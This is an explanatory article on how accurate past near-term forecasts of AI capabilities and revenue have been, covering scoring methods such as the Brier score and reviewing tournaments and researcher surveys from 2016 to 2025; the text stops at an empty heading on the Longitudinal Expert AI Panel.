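# How accurate near-term forecasts of AI capabilities and AI decision systems have been

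## What is forecast and how a forecast is scored

A forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) is a statement of what AI systems will do, earn or decide by some later time. Researchers make such forecasts in surveys, contestants make them in tournaments, company leaders and their critics make them in interviews, and analysts make them by extending past trends. A near-term forecast covers roughly the next one to three years, so people can soon check it. Vendors of AI software make a related claim about the present, that a product already reads scans, prices risks or predicts crimes as well as a trained person does. People act on both forecasts and vendor claims before the evidence is available.

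Some forecasts concern a capability, meaning what a system can do in a test. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, a set of questions on a website where thousands of people post probabilities, included one about the best score that any system would reach by 31 December 2025 on FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. Other forecasts concern an application: what people deploy, buy or earn. The same survey had a question about the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, on the same date. (Annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve.)

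People who forecast benchmark scores accurately may not forecast revenue accurately. When 421 people took a version of this survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The median forecast for revenue was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion.

A decision system is software whose output is, or directly drives, a decision such as a diagnosis, a price or a loan. Claiming that such a system has human-level accuracy means claiming that it errs no more often than a stated group of people on a stated set of cases. The claim can't be checked unless both the group and the cases are specified. "As accurate as a doctor", for example, doesn't specify which doctors, which patients or which hospital. The claim is also implicitly a forecast, because the buyer will use the system on next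 year's patients, on whom it hasn't been tested.

### What makes a forecast gradable

A prediction that AI will "transform" accounting this year is too vague to score, because "transform" doesn't specify a measurable change. Suppose a consultant makes this prediction in January. By December, most large firms have bought an AI tool, but their headcount has not changed and junior staff still correct the tool's mistakes. Someone could call the prediction right because of the purchases or wrong because of the headcount. Both readings fit the wording, so the consultant can choose whichever looks better.

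The consultant could get a bad score on this version of the forecast: "By 31 December, at least 60 of the country's 200 largest accounting firms will have announced publicly that software writes the first draft of most of their clients' tax returns. I put the probability at 25%. In January, an outside auditor will count the firms that announced this by the deadline, and a firm that has announced nothing counts as a no." It has a date, a measure, a probability and a resolution rule, which is set in advance and determines how the question is answered. "Resolution" can mean either this rule or the answer it gives.

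A forecast's score depends on its deadline as much as on what it measures. The State of AI Report predicted in 2023 that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. The report marked this as a miss a year later, though the prediction came true afterward. The report grades its own predictions and includes a category for partial success. Of 69 predictions, it counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, which is a success rate of 48% if only full hits count and 57% if a partial earns half credit.

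A forecast of a quantity expresses uncertainty with a range rather than a single probability. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, gave a median forecast of $110 billion for the three companies' combined annualised revenue in December 2026, with a 20% chance that it would be below $60 billion and a 20% chance that it would be above $300 billion. Her list for the same year also includes less precisely defined items, such as whether an AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. Where a direct test is impractical, she will rely on the judgment of friends who know the systems well. This method is transparent and probably fair, but another forecaster's friends might judge the same item differently.

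Even careful rules for scoring a forecast sometimes fail. One question in the 2025 survey was about the risk level OpenAI would assign to its models for persuading people, but OpenAI dropped that category in April. The maintainers of OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, changed most of the tasks in July, which made it hard for Epoch AI to compare scores across the year. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that Metaculus annuls roughly 8% of its questions for ambiguity or other faults.

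### The Brier score

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a way to grade rain forecasts that would not tempt forecasters to say anything other than what they thought. The Brier score, in its usual modern form, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, and one who gave it 60% scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16.

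| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

A forecaster's overall score is the average of their scores over many questions. Forecasting 50% every time guarantees a score of 0.25, while picking probabilities at random gives a worse score, 0.33 on average.

Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Lower scores are better, and the second term is zero only when p equals q. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if it rewards honest forecasts in this way. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards the probability placed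 on what happened, with higher scores better. Asked whether a fair die will land on six, a forecaster who honestly says 17% averages 0.72 under that rule, while one who says 5% averages 0.80.

The first term, q(1 − q), is the uncertainty of the question itself, and it remains even when the forecaster is honest. Someone who knows that each of a hundred events has a 30% chance, and says so, will still average a Brier score of about 0.21. Scores from different sets of questions are therefore not directly comparable. Metaculus relied on this point when critics called its forecasts about AI "near chance". Its 64 resolved yes/no questions on AI had an average Brier score of 0.207, and in a simulation even a perfectly calibrated forecaster did worse than that nearly a quarter of the time. The defence is reasonable, but it also means that 64 questions were too few to establish that the forecasts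 were good.

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are double today's. Some platforms prefer a logarithmic score, which penalizes misplaced certainty more heavily. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if right and loses 2.3 if wrong.

### Calibration, medians and baselines

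Forecasts are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should happen. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, rain followed only half of the forecasts of 80% or more, and he advised the forecaster to adjust the scale. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Where it rains on three days in ten, a person who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which days are more likely to be rainy.

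For ranges, the equivalent check is coverage. If people give 80% intervals, about 80% of the intervals should contain the result. In the 2025 survey, 87% of the intervals contained the result for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, and 58% did for revenue. But all 111 revenue intervals were scored against the same figure, so one surprising result made many of them miss together. The 58% is therefore weaker evidence about forecasters' judgment than 111 independent tests would be.

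A group's median forecast, the middle one when all are in order, is usually more accurate than its members' individual forecasts because errors in opposite directions largely cancel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, taking the median improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasts. The participants were subject experts and superforecasters, people with top records in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Taking the median does not remove errors that everyone shares. The superforecasters gave 2.3% to an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened, and the experts gave 8.6%. Both forecasts score poorly on that question, at 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts.

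Even a good average score means little unless it is compared with how a mechanical forecast would have scored on the same questions. Two common baselines are "no change" and "the trend continues". Individual participants in the 2022 tournament beat neither. Their median forecast did somewhat better than "no change", though the evidence is weak, and did not beat the trend. This is partly because many questions were about rare events, which did not occur, or quantities that change slowly. AI test scores have mostly been rising, so "no change" is easy to beat on them and the trend is a more useful baseline.

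Forecasters can express the comparison as the percentage by which their error was lower than the baseline's. In Brier's worked example, ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. It rained on 30% of those days, and forecasting 30% every day would have scored 0.42. The forecasts' error was therefore about 55% lower than the baseline's.

### Benchmarks, time horizons and uplift

Most capability forecasts refer to a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Scores are usually the percentage of tasks solved. RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, instead assigns 0 to the code the system starts with and 1 to a strong human solution, so a score of 1.13 means the system beat that solution. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between systems. Contamination,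 the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, inflates a system's score.

A time horizon measures an AI system's capability as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, the research organisation behind the measure, estimates it from success rates on over a hundred tasks, mainly in software (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). A two-hour horizon does not mean that the system works unattended for two hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in two hours. In May 2026 METR warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, so grading it depends on METR building longer tests.

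Uplift is how much faster or better people work with AI than without it. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists it as a topic in the AI Digest questionnaire for 2026, along with benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion. Estimates of uplift depend on whether they measure speed or value. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working 3x as fast but producing only 1.4x to 2x as much value, depending on the wording. One likely reason is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an attractive dashboard. Self-reports also tend to be too high. In an earlier METR study, people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. A forecast of "2x uplift" can therefore be scored only if it states what doubles and who measures it.

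### Which forecasts get graded, and how many of them count

Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 had resolved when the Forecasting Research Institute graded it. Questions that resolve early are a skewed sample. A question like "Will a company do this before 2030?" can resolve yes in 2026, but it usually can't resolve no until 2030. If only resolved questions of this kind are graded in 2026, the noes are left out, and a forecaster who said yes to everything would score well.

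The skew can also go in the other direction. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the question had resolved by 2025, the answer had to be no. In one dataset of past questions used to test AI models, at least 3.8% had resolved early in a way that gave away the answer. The same reasoning applies to records of human forecasts. Choosing among questions after the fact can skew a score too. The Metaculus critics graded a subset of the AI questions and got 0.237, while the full set gave 0.207. Metaculus' *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* recommends fixing the scoring method before any data arrive, because once the results are known, people can usually find a method that favours the side they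 prefer.

Ranking forecasters reliably also takes many questions. *The forecasting proficiency test*, an essay by a participant in the project that first identified superforecasters, estimates that it takes around 100 distinct questions to separate accurate forecasters from lucky ones. FutureSearch estimates that it takes over 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one. The 2025 survey had eleven questions, one of which never resolved, so its ranking of individuals is mostly noise, though the group's median may still be informative.

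Those eleven were not independent, either. Metaculus gives the example of a question about the spread of mpox, a viral disease, that it posed separately for 15 countries. If the disease spreads, many of the answers will become yes together, so the set provides more information than one question but much less than 15 independent ones. Metaculus proposes giving each question in a group of N related ones a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). Three related questions then count as 1.5, and 64 count as about six. The exact formula is a judgment call, but applying the weights moved one forecasting program with more than 100 graded questions from 18th place to 36th.

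A single AI release can affect the outcomes of several forecasting questions at once. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, the best reported score rose from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath and from 55% to about 72% on SWE-bench Verified, so forecasters who had expected a slow year were too low on both. Paleka and colleagues point out that when outcomes are linked like this, a forecaster who picks one scenario and answers every question as if it were certain will do badly if that scenario doesn't happen, but is much more likely to finish first than a careful rival who spreads the probability across scenarios. Among several hundred entrants, some will have bet on fast progress and some on slow, so the top of a one-year ranking will tend to hold people who happened to pick the right scenario.

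## Tournaments and researcher surveys held from 2016 to 2023

Between 2016 and 2023, several groups collected forecasts about AI with specific dates and numbers, and enough of those dates have passed to grade the forecasts. Some organisers paid contestants for accuracy, while others emailed questionnaires to AI researchers and offered no reward for accuracy. Most of these forecasters underestimated AI in language and mathematics, though they overestimated it in some other areas.

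### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. For each of four benchmarks, contestants forecast the best score any AI system would have reached by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The two most notable benchmarks were MATH, which contains competition problems for strong high-school students, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. Each forecasting question had a prize pool of $5,000.

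The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that the contestants' combined forecast for June 2022 was 12.7% and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, they forecast 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the contestants' distributions. The errors were smaller on the other two benchmarks, which tested vision. Systems improved somewhat faster than forecast at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat more slowly at recognising images altered to fool them.

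The 50.3% came from Google's Minerva model, and Google published it on the day the question resolved. If Google had published it a day later, the official answer would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The size of the miss was therefore partly luck. But the same contestants had forecast a little over 50% for June 2025, and Minerva reached that level three years early.

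Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range contestants could enter, which may explain some of their overconfidence. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider range would have put the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, but that the MATH result would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, which used a tool without that limit. The MATH result of 50.3% was already around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

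In 2021 the available evidence pointed to slow progress. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" said that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that large gains would need better algorithms, as Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper recount on their blog, Planned Obsolescence. Extending that trend would also have failed to predict Minerva's score. But researchers had tried only a few systems on MATH, and a low first score on a new benchmark is weak evidence that scores will stay low. A commenter on Steinhardt's post pointed to LAMBADA, an older language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

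The June 2023 results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared five sets of forecasts. In his own, from July 2022, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's contestants had an extra month of information. Their range included the MATH result, but the MMLU result was again far outside it. Steinhardt ranked the AI experts from a separate 2022 tournament third, that tournament's superforecasters fourth and Hypermind last. The 2022 tournament had no question about 2023, so he judged its participants by comparing their forecasts for 2024 with newer ones on Metaculus.

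*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the finding that Metaculus and Steinhardt were best calibrated. Two results are too few to establish calibration, especially since both came from one model, GPT-4. Steinhardt's written reasoning is better evidence of skill. He listed possible sources of improvement on MATH, including larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and found a gain of 14 percentage points easy to imagine. He later put the actual gain at 18 points and attributed most of it to sources on his list, though he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data.

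MATH soon stopped being a useful forecasting target. By August 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could run code had reached 84.3%, and by 2025 leading models scored above 97% on a 500-problem subset.

### The Metaculus AI Progress tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned Metaculus to run a tournament of 111 questions about AI. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. The questions covered benchmark scores and three other measures of progress: computing power, the number of new research papers, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

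In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked for bias by finding where each result fell in the crowd's forecast distribution. If a crowd is unbiased, results should fall evenly across its distributions, with as many in the bottom tenth as in the top tenth. The results for all questions together were consistent with that, but errors in opposite directions had cancelled out. Benchmark scores were higher than forecast, while computing power and paper counts were lower. Economic indicators were also slightly lower, though that could easily be chance.

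One interpretation is that AI improves quickly on well-defined tests while its effects on the wider world lag behind. Prieto considers this but doubts that some of the measures are relevant. One tracked the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations rather than train AI, and paper counts over six months partly reflect conference deadlines. Most of the forecasts also came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The 2025 survey fits the interpretation poorly, because forecasters were close on the FrontierMath benchmark but far too low on revenue.

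The crowd was less accurate on the AI questions than is usual for Metaculus. Its average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's resolved questions about quantities. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero, and about 30% of the crowd's forecasts did no better than that. When the crowd was too optimistic, the result fell below its 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. Scores were no better on questions with more forecasters. The AI questions may have been harder than the site's others, or the prize money may not have attracted careful work.

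### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The separate tournament in Steinhardt's ranking was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. They made and discussed forecasts in four stages, and were rewarded for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Many of the questions were about threats to humanity over the coming decades, but the 38 that had resolved by mid-2025 were short-range.

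Four of these were about what AI systems could do. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the probability each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred. QuALITY is a benchmark of questions about long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
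| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three benchmarks, the percentages appear to be the chance of a score at least as high as the one reached. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average only 50% on such figures, because half of all results should be above the median forecast. By that standard the experts were moderately too low on the benchmarks and the superforecasters were severely too low. All four outcomes also depended on the same advance in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The expert figures may come from very few people: on another question, about the date of advanced AI, only nine AI specialists answered, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

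Experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, and this made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and experts' was 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working within their own fields were about equally accurate. Choosing the more accurate group for a given field in 2022 would have required knowing whether that field was about to speed up.

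The mix of questions helped trend extrapolation beat individual participants. When an unlikely event does not happen, a rule that gave it almost no chance gets a nearly perfect score, and a person who gave it a 5% chance scores slightly worse. When a quantity changes slowly, extrapolating the trend produces a small error, while a person who expects a breakthrough or a slump can make a large one.

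Taking the median forecast removes much of this individual error. Suppose extrapolating the trend gives 65, the result is 66, and three people forecast 55, 67 and 80. Their errors are 11, 1 and 14, which average almost 9. Their median forecast, 67, is off by only 1, but so is the trend. The tournament's median forecast did not beat the trend either.

A trend line may not have predicted the AI results, because the rule won across a set of questions that included weapons and energy, and the trend on MATH was nearly flat before Minerva. *Crowd outperforms projections from historical data in early results*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reports the opposite result for CSET's own crowd. CSET urges caution because it had few questions, and some stayed open during the period they covered, so contestants could have seen part of the answer.

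The organisers also wanted to know whether short-run accuracy could show whose views on long-run risk to trust. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, most of all about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

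There are at least two plausible reasons. With only 38 questions, some of them closely related, luck accounts for much of each person's score and would hide a modest correlation. The short-run questions also have little to do with what people disagree about in the long run. A person can correctly expect an AI to win an olympiad medal and still believe that people will keep such systems under control, and someone who forecasts hydrogen prices well may have no insight into either matter.

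More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Both groups also expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million, which already looks much too low. Planned Obsolescence noted these forecasts in 2023, when Cotra expected a run costing more than $1 billion by 2025, and the State of AI Report has since recorded a run of that size. A commenter who looked up the tournament's data found that the experts had started out much higher than the superforecasters and lowered their forecasts after discussion, which seems to have made them less accurate.

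### The AI Impacts surveys

Surveys of researchers covered a wider range of abilities than the tournaments did. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, surveyed people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in 2019.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% |
| 2019 | 296 after exclusions | 20% before exclusions |
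| 2022 | about 740 | 17% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% |

The three AI Impacts surveys had 32 tasks in common, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Each respondent received a random subset of the questions, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Some estimated the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, while others estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

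In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) graded the first survey in February 2023 and judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. The respondents had expected about nine. Their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, which worsened to between 0.24 and 0.29 when he moved all the dates earlier or later by a factor of 1.2 or 1.5. This suggests that the respondents were about right on the overall pace of AI progress.

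The experts were less accurate at predicting which tasks AI would achieve first. A forecaster who expected nine successes but didn't know which would have given every task a 28% chance and scored about 0.22, almost the same as the experts. Randomly shuffling the experts' forecasts among the tasks gave a score of 0.31. Levermore took the gap between this and the experts' actual score as slight evidence that they knew which areas would move fastest, but shuffling is an easy baseline to beat because it attaches confident forecasts to the wrong tasks. Levermore also rounded the experts' probabilities to 10%, 50% or 90%, which probably made their score a little worse. AI progressed faster than the experts expected in text and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics.

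Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, reached a similar verdict that June. He counted six tasks that AI had achieved earlier than the median forecast and six on which it was late. AI's failure to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds was the only result outside the experts' 90% range. Alexander's list of achieved tasks differs from Levermore's only on writing a good high-school history essay. Levermore counted it as not yet achieved in February 2023, while Alexander counted it as achieved that year, as the median respondent had predicted. The experts had given nine more tasks even odds of being achieved by 2026. Two of these, assembling any Lego set and beating people in a 5 km race, need robots, and the 2016 forecasts had already been too optimistic about robot tasks.

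Alexander thought the 2022 survey was far worse. AI had done nine tasks before the median forecast date and none after it. This count is weaker evidence against the survey than it looks, because the earliest median date for any task was 2024, so no task could have been late by June 2023.

Alexander's other evidence is stronger. Respondents had given eight of those nine tasks less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. In a well-calibrated set of 32 forecasts, only about three tasks would ever arrive before the date by which respondents gave them a 10% chance. ChatGPT was released about three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled that it had achieved five of the tasks. The respondents' median forecasts for those five were between four and ten years. Respondents also expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but the judges ruled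 that a program called Pluribus had already reached that level in 2019.

The same kind of expert seemed accurate in 2016 and badly wrong in 2022. Alexander suggests that people may answer with a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of the task, whatever the current date. If they always say a fairly hard task is about six years away, they will be right only when it really is six years away. The data partly support this. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had always named the same wait, and not at all if they had kept to the same date.

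The 2019 survey suggests that researchers did respond to some news. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found that the date by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of writing a bestselling novel had moved from 2059 to 2034 in three years, possibly because of advances in language models. They also recontacted the 2016 respondents and matched 49 of them with their earlier answers. But those 49 had pushed back their forecast for machines that outperform people at every task from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the change could be due to chance.

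AI Impacts repeated its survey in October 2023, after a year of public attention to ChatGPT. Participants were offered $50 regardless of their answers, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that forecasts for the 32 repeated tasks moved earlier by only a year on average, and that forecasts for 11 of those tasks moved later. Respondents gave at least even odds that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, and at least even odds that it could write a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new release by then.

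The surveyed researchers expected mathematics to take much longer. They forecast 22 years for proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, and 27 years for solving long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million prize each. Both happened in about three years. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. About five months before the year ended, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that she had decided the prediction had failed, though the case proved more ambiguous than she had first assumed. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). AI Impacts ran a further survey in December 2024, and the Forecasting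 Research Institute has since started a standing expert panel called LEAP.

### How the wording affects the grades

The AI Impacts questions were about when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could get an AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Graders can usually see only what labs have done, so Levermore gave labs an extra year and checked forecasts for late 2021 against what was public in early 2023. He still thought his count of ten was probably conservative, because labs may not have attempted some feasible tasks or may have kept the results private.

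The survey's definition of feasibility affects the favourable verdict on the 2016 forecasts. If a well-funded lab could have beaten the best Angry Birds players by 2022 but none tried, the forecast that looks like the panel's worst miss was correct. Counting every task of that kind as achieved would raise the total above ten, and the respondents would look too cautious rather than about right. The 2022 forecasts would look even worse than in Alexander's account, because the tasks that ChatGPT achieved in November 2022 were almost certainly feasible by that definition in the summer, so the correct answer was zero years.

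Graders also have to decide what counts as success. Alexander counted human-level speech transcription and building a 3D scene from a video as achieved in his results for the 2016 survey, but not in his results for the 2022 survey. Changing two rulings would not make the 2022 forecasts accurate, but it could easily change the balance in a count of six early and six late.

Small changes in how the question was asked also changed the forecasts. In 2016, people asked for a year gave a 50% chance of a top-40 song by an AI within 10 years, while people asked for a probability gave it 27.5%. Levermore checked ten tasks and found that asking for a probability implied a later date for five, the same date for three and an earlier date for two. He scored only the year answers. Since the probability answers tended to imply later dates, including them might have made the panel's forecasts later.

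The effect is much larger for distant goals. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that people who named years gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task in 17 years, while the answers of those who named probabilities implied 34 years. The combined forecast was 2047. The forecast for machines being able to do every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same goal, was 2116.

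## Year-ahead forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Tournaments and surveys before 2024 mostly asked for forecasts several years ahead. Two newer projects collect forecasts for the next year or so and the reasons behind them. AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, surveyed people at the end of 2024 about what would happen in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute has been surveying a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since June 2025. AI Digest's respondents came close on most benchmarks, while the LEAP experts' forecasts for mathematics and programming were far too low.

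### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people answered at least part of it (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Epoch AI reports that AI Digest found most of them through X and its own newsletter. About 73% said they had worked on or studied AI, though four in five of those had five years' experience or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. This group was more inclined than most to expect fast progress, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate AI researchers are in general.

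| Benchmark | Best score given to respondents at first | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

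The median forecast was off by at most 20 percentage points on the four benchmarks scored in percentages, whereas a forecast of no change would have been off by 26 to 48 points.

The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly because the survey was still open when OpenAI announced o3, about three weeks after it began. The model's score of 24% already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered by then. Their median was therefore at least 16 points too low, and later respondents' higher forecasts raised the overall median to nearly the correct value.

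On Cybench, some respondents argued that the tasks were hard but did not extrapolate from past scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because these would attract scrutiny. The survey also contributed to the error by giving the best existing score as 35%. The US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1 model, but Binksmith and colleagues did not know this. Starting from 45%, a respondent who expected a gain of 27 points would have forecast 72%, which would have halved the error.

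SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median was too high. Respondents reasoned that companies train their models specifically for this test, and that scores usually rise quickly to the ceiling once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI considers these arguments sound and finds the shortfall slightly puzzling, since models have collectively solved 87% of the problems. The starting point may again partly explain the shortfall. Some respondents began from o3's reported 72%, which the organisers did not count because o3 had five attempts at each problem.

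The RE-Bench score comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Nobody had tested two newer models that might have scored higher, so the forecast may have been too low. On OSWorld, AI scored 72.6%, almost the same as the 72.4% scored by computer-science students on the same tasks. The median respondent had expected AI to close most of the gap with the students, but not all of it.

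People who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. The later group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Long-run views and one-year forecasts need not be linked, because a person can expect scores to rise quickly and still think that benchmarks are weak evidence of how soon machines will replace workers.

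### Risk levels, biology and public concern

OpenAI used to rate its models from low to critical in four areas of risk, and the survey included a question on whether each rating would rise during 2025.

| Area | Rise in question | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
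| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | No answer, as OpenAI dropped the category |

The three answered questions give an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% on every question. Much of that score comes from the weapons question, whose resolution was a close call. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to annul it, because OpenAI had replaced its rating system and tracked biological and chemical risks differently. They later resolved it as yes. Without it, the average would have been 0.14.

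Epoch AI says respondents got the weapons forecast wrong mainly because they misjudged how much AI could help people without expertise. Under OpenAI's definition, a model could reach the high level by either enabling an expert to develop a novel threat or giving meaningfully better help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents focused on novel threats and argued, probably correctly, that models would not invent truly novel ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 appears to have qualified through the help it could give people with basic training.

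Specialists made a similar mistake. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, the Forecasting Research Institute posted a study in July 2025 in which 46 biosecurity and biology experts and 22 superforecasters forecast biological risks from language models. The experts expected AI to reach one of the study's capability thresholds around 2030, but a model had already crossed it. Experts who do not test current models themselves can easily be a year or more out of date, and a forecast that starts from outdated capabilities will be too low even if it gets the rate of progress right.

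Respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2% by the end of 2025, but the result was about 0.6%, up from about 0.4% a year earlier. A few forecast more than 5% because they expected job losses and worries about AI safety to alarm the public. The respondents' forecasts of AI companies' revenue, however, were far too low.

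### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

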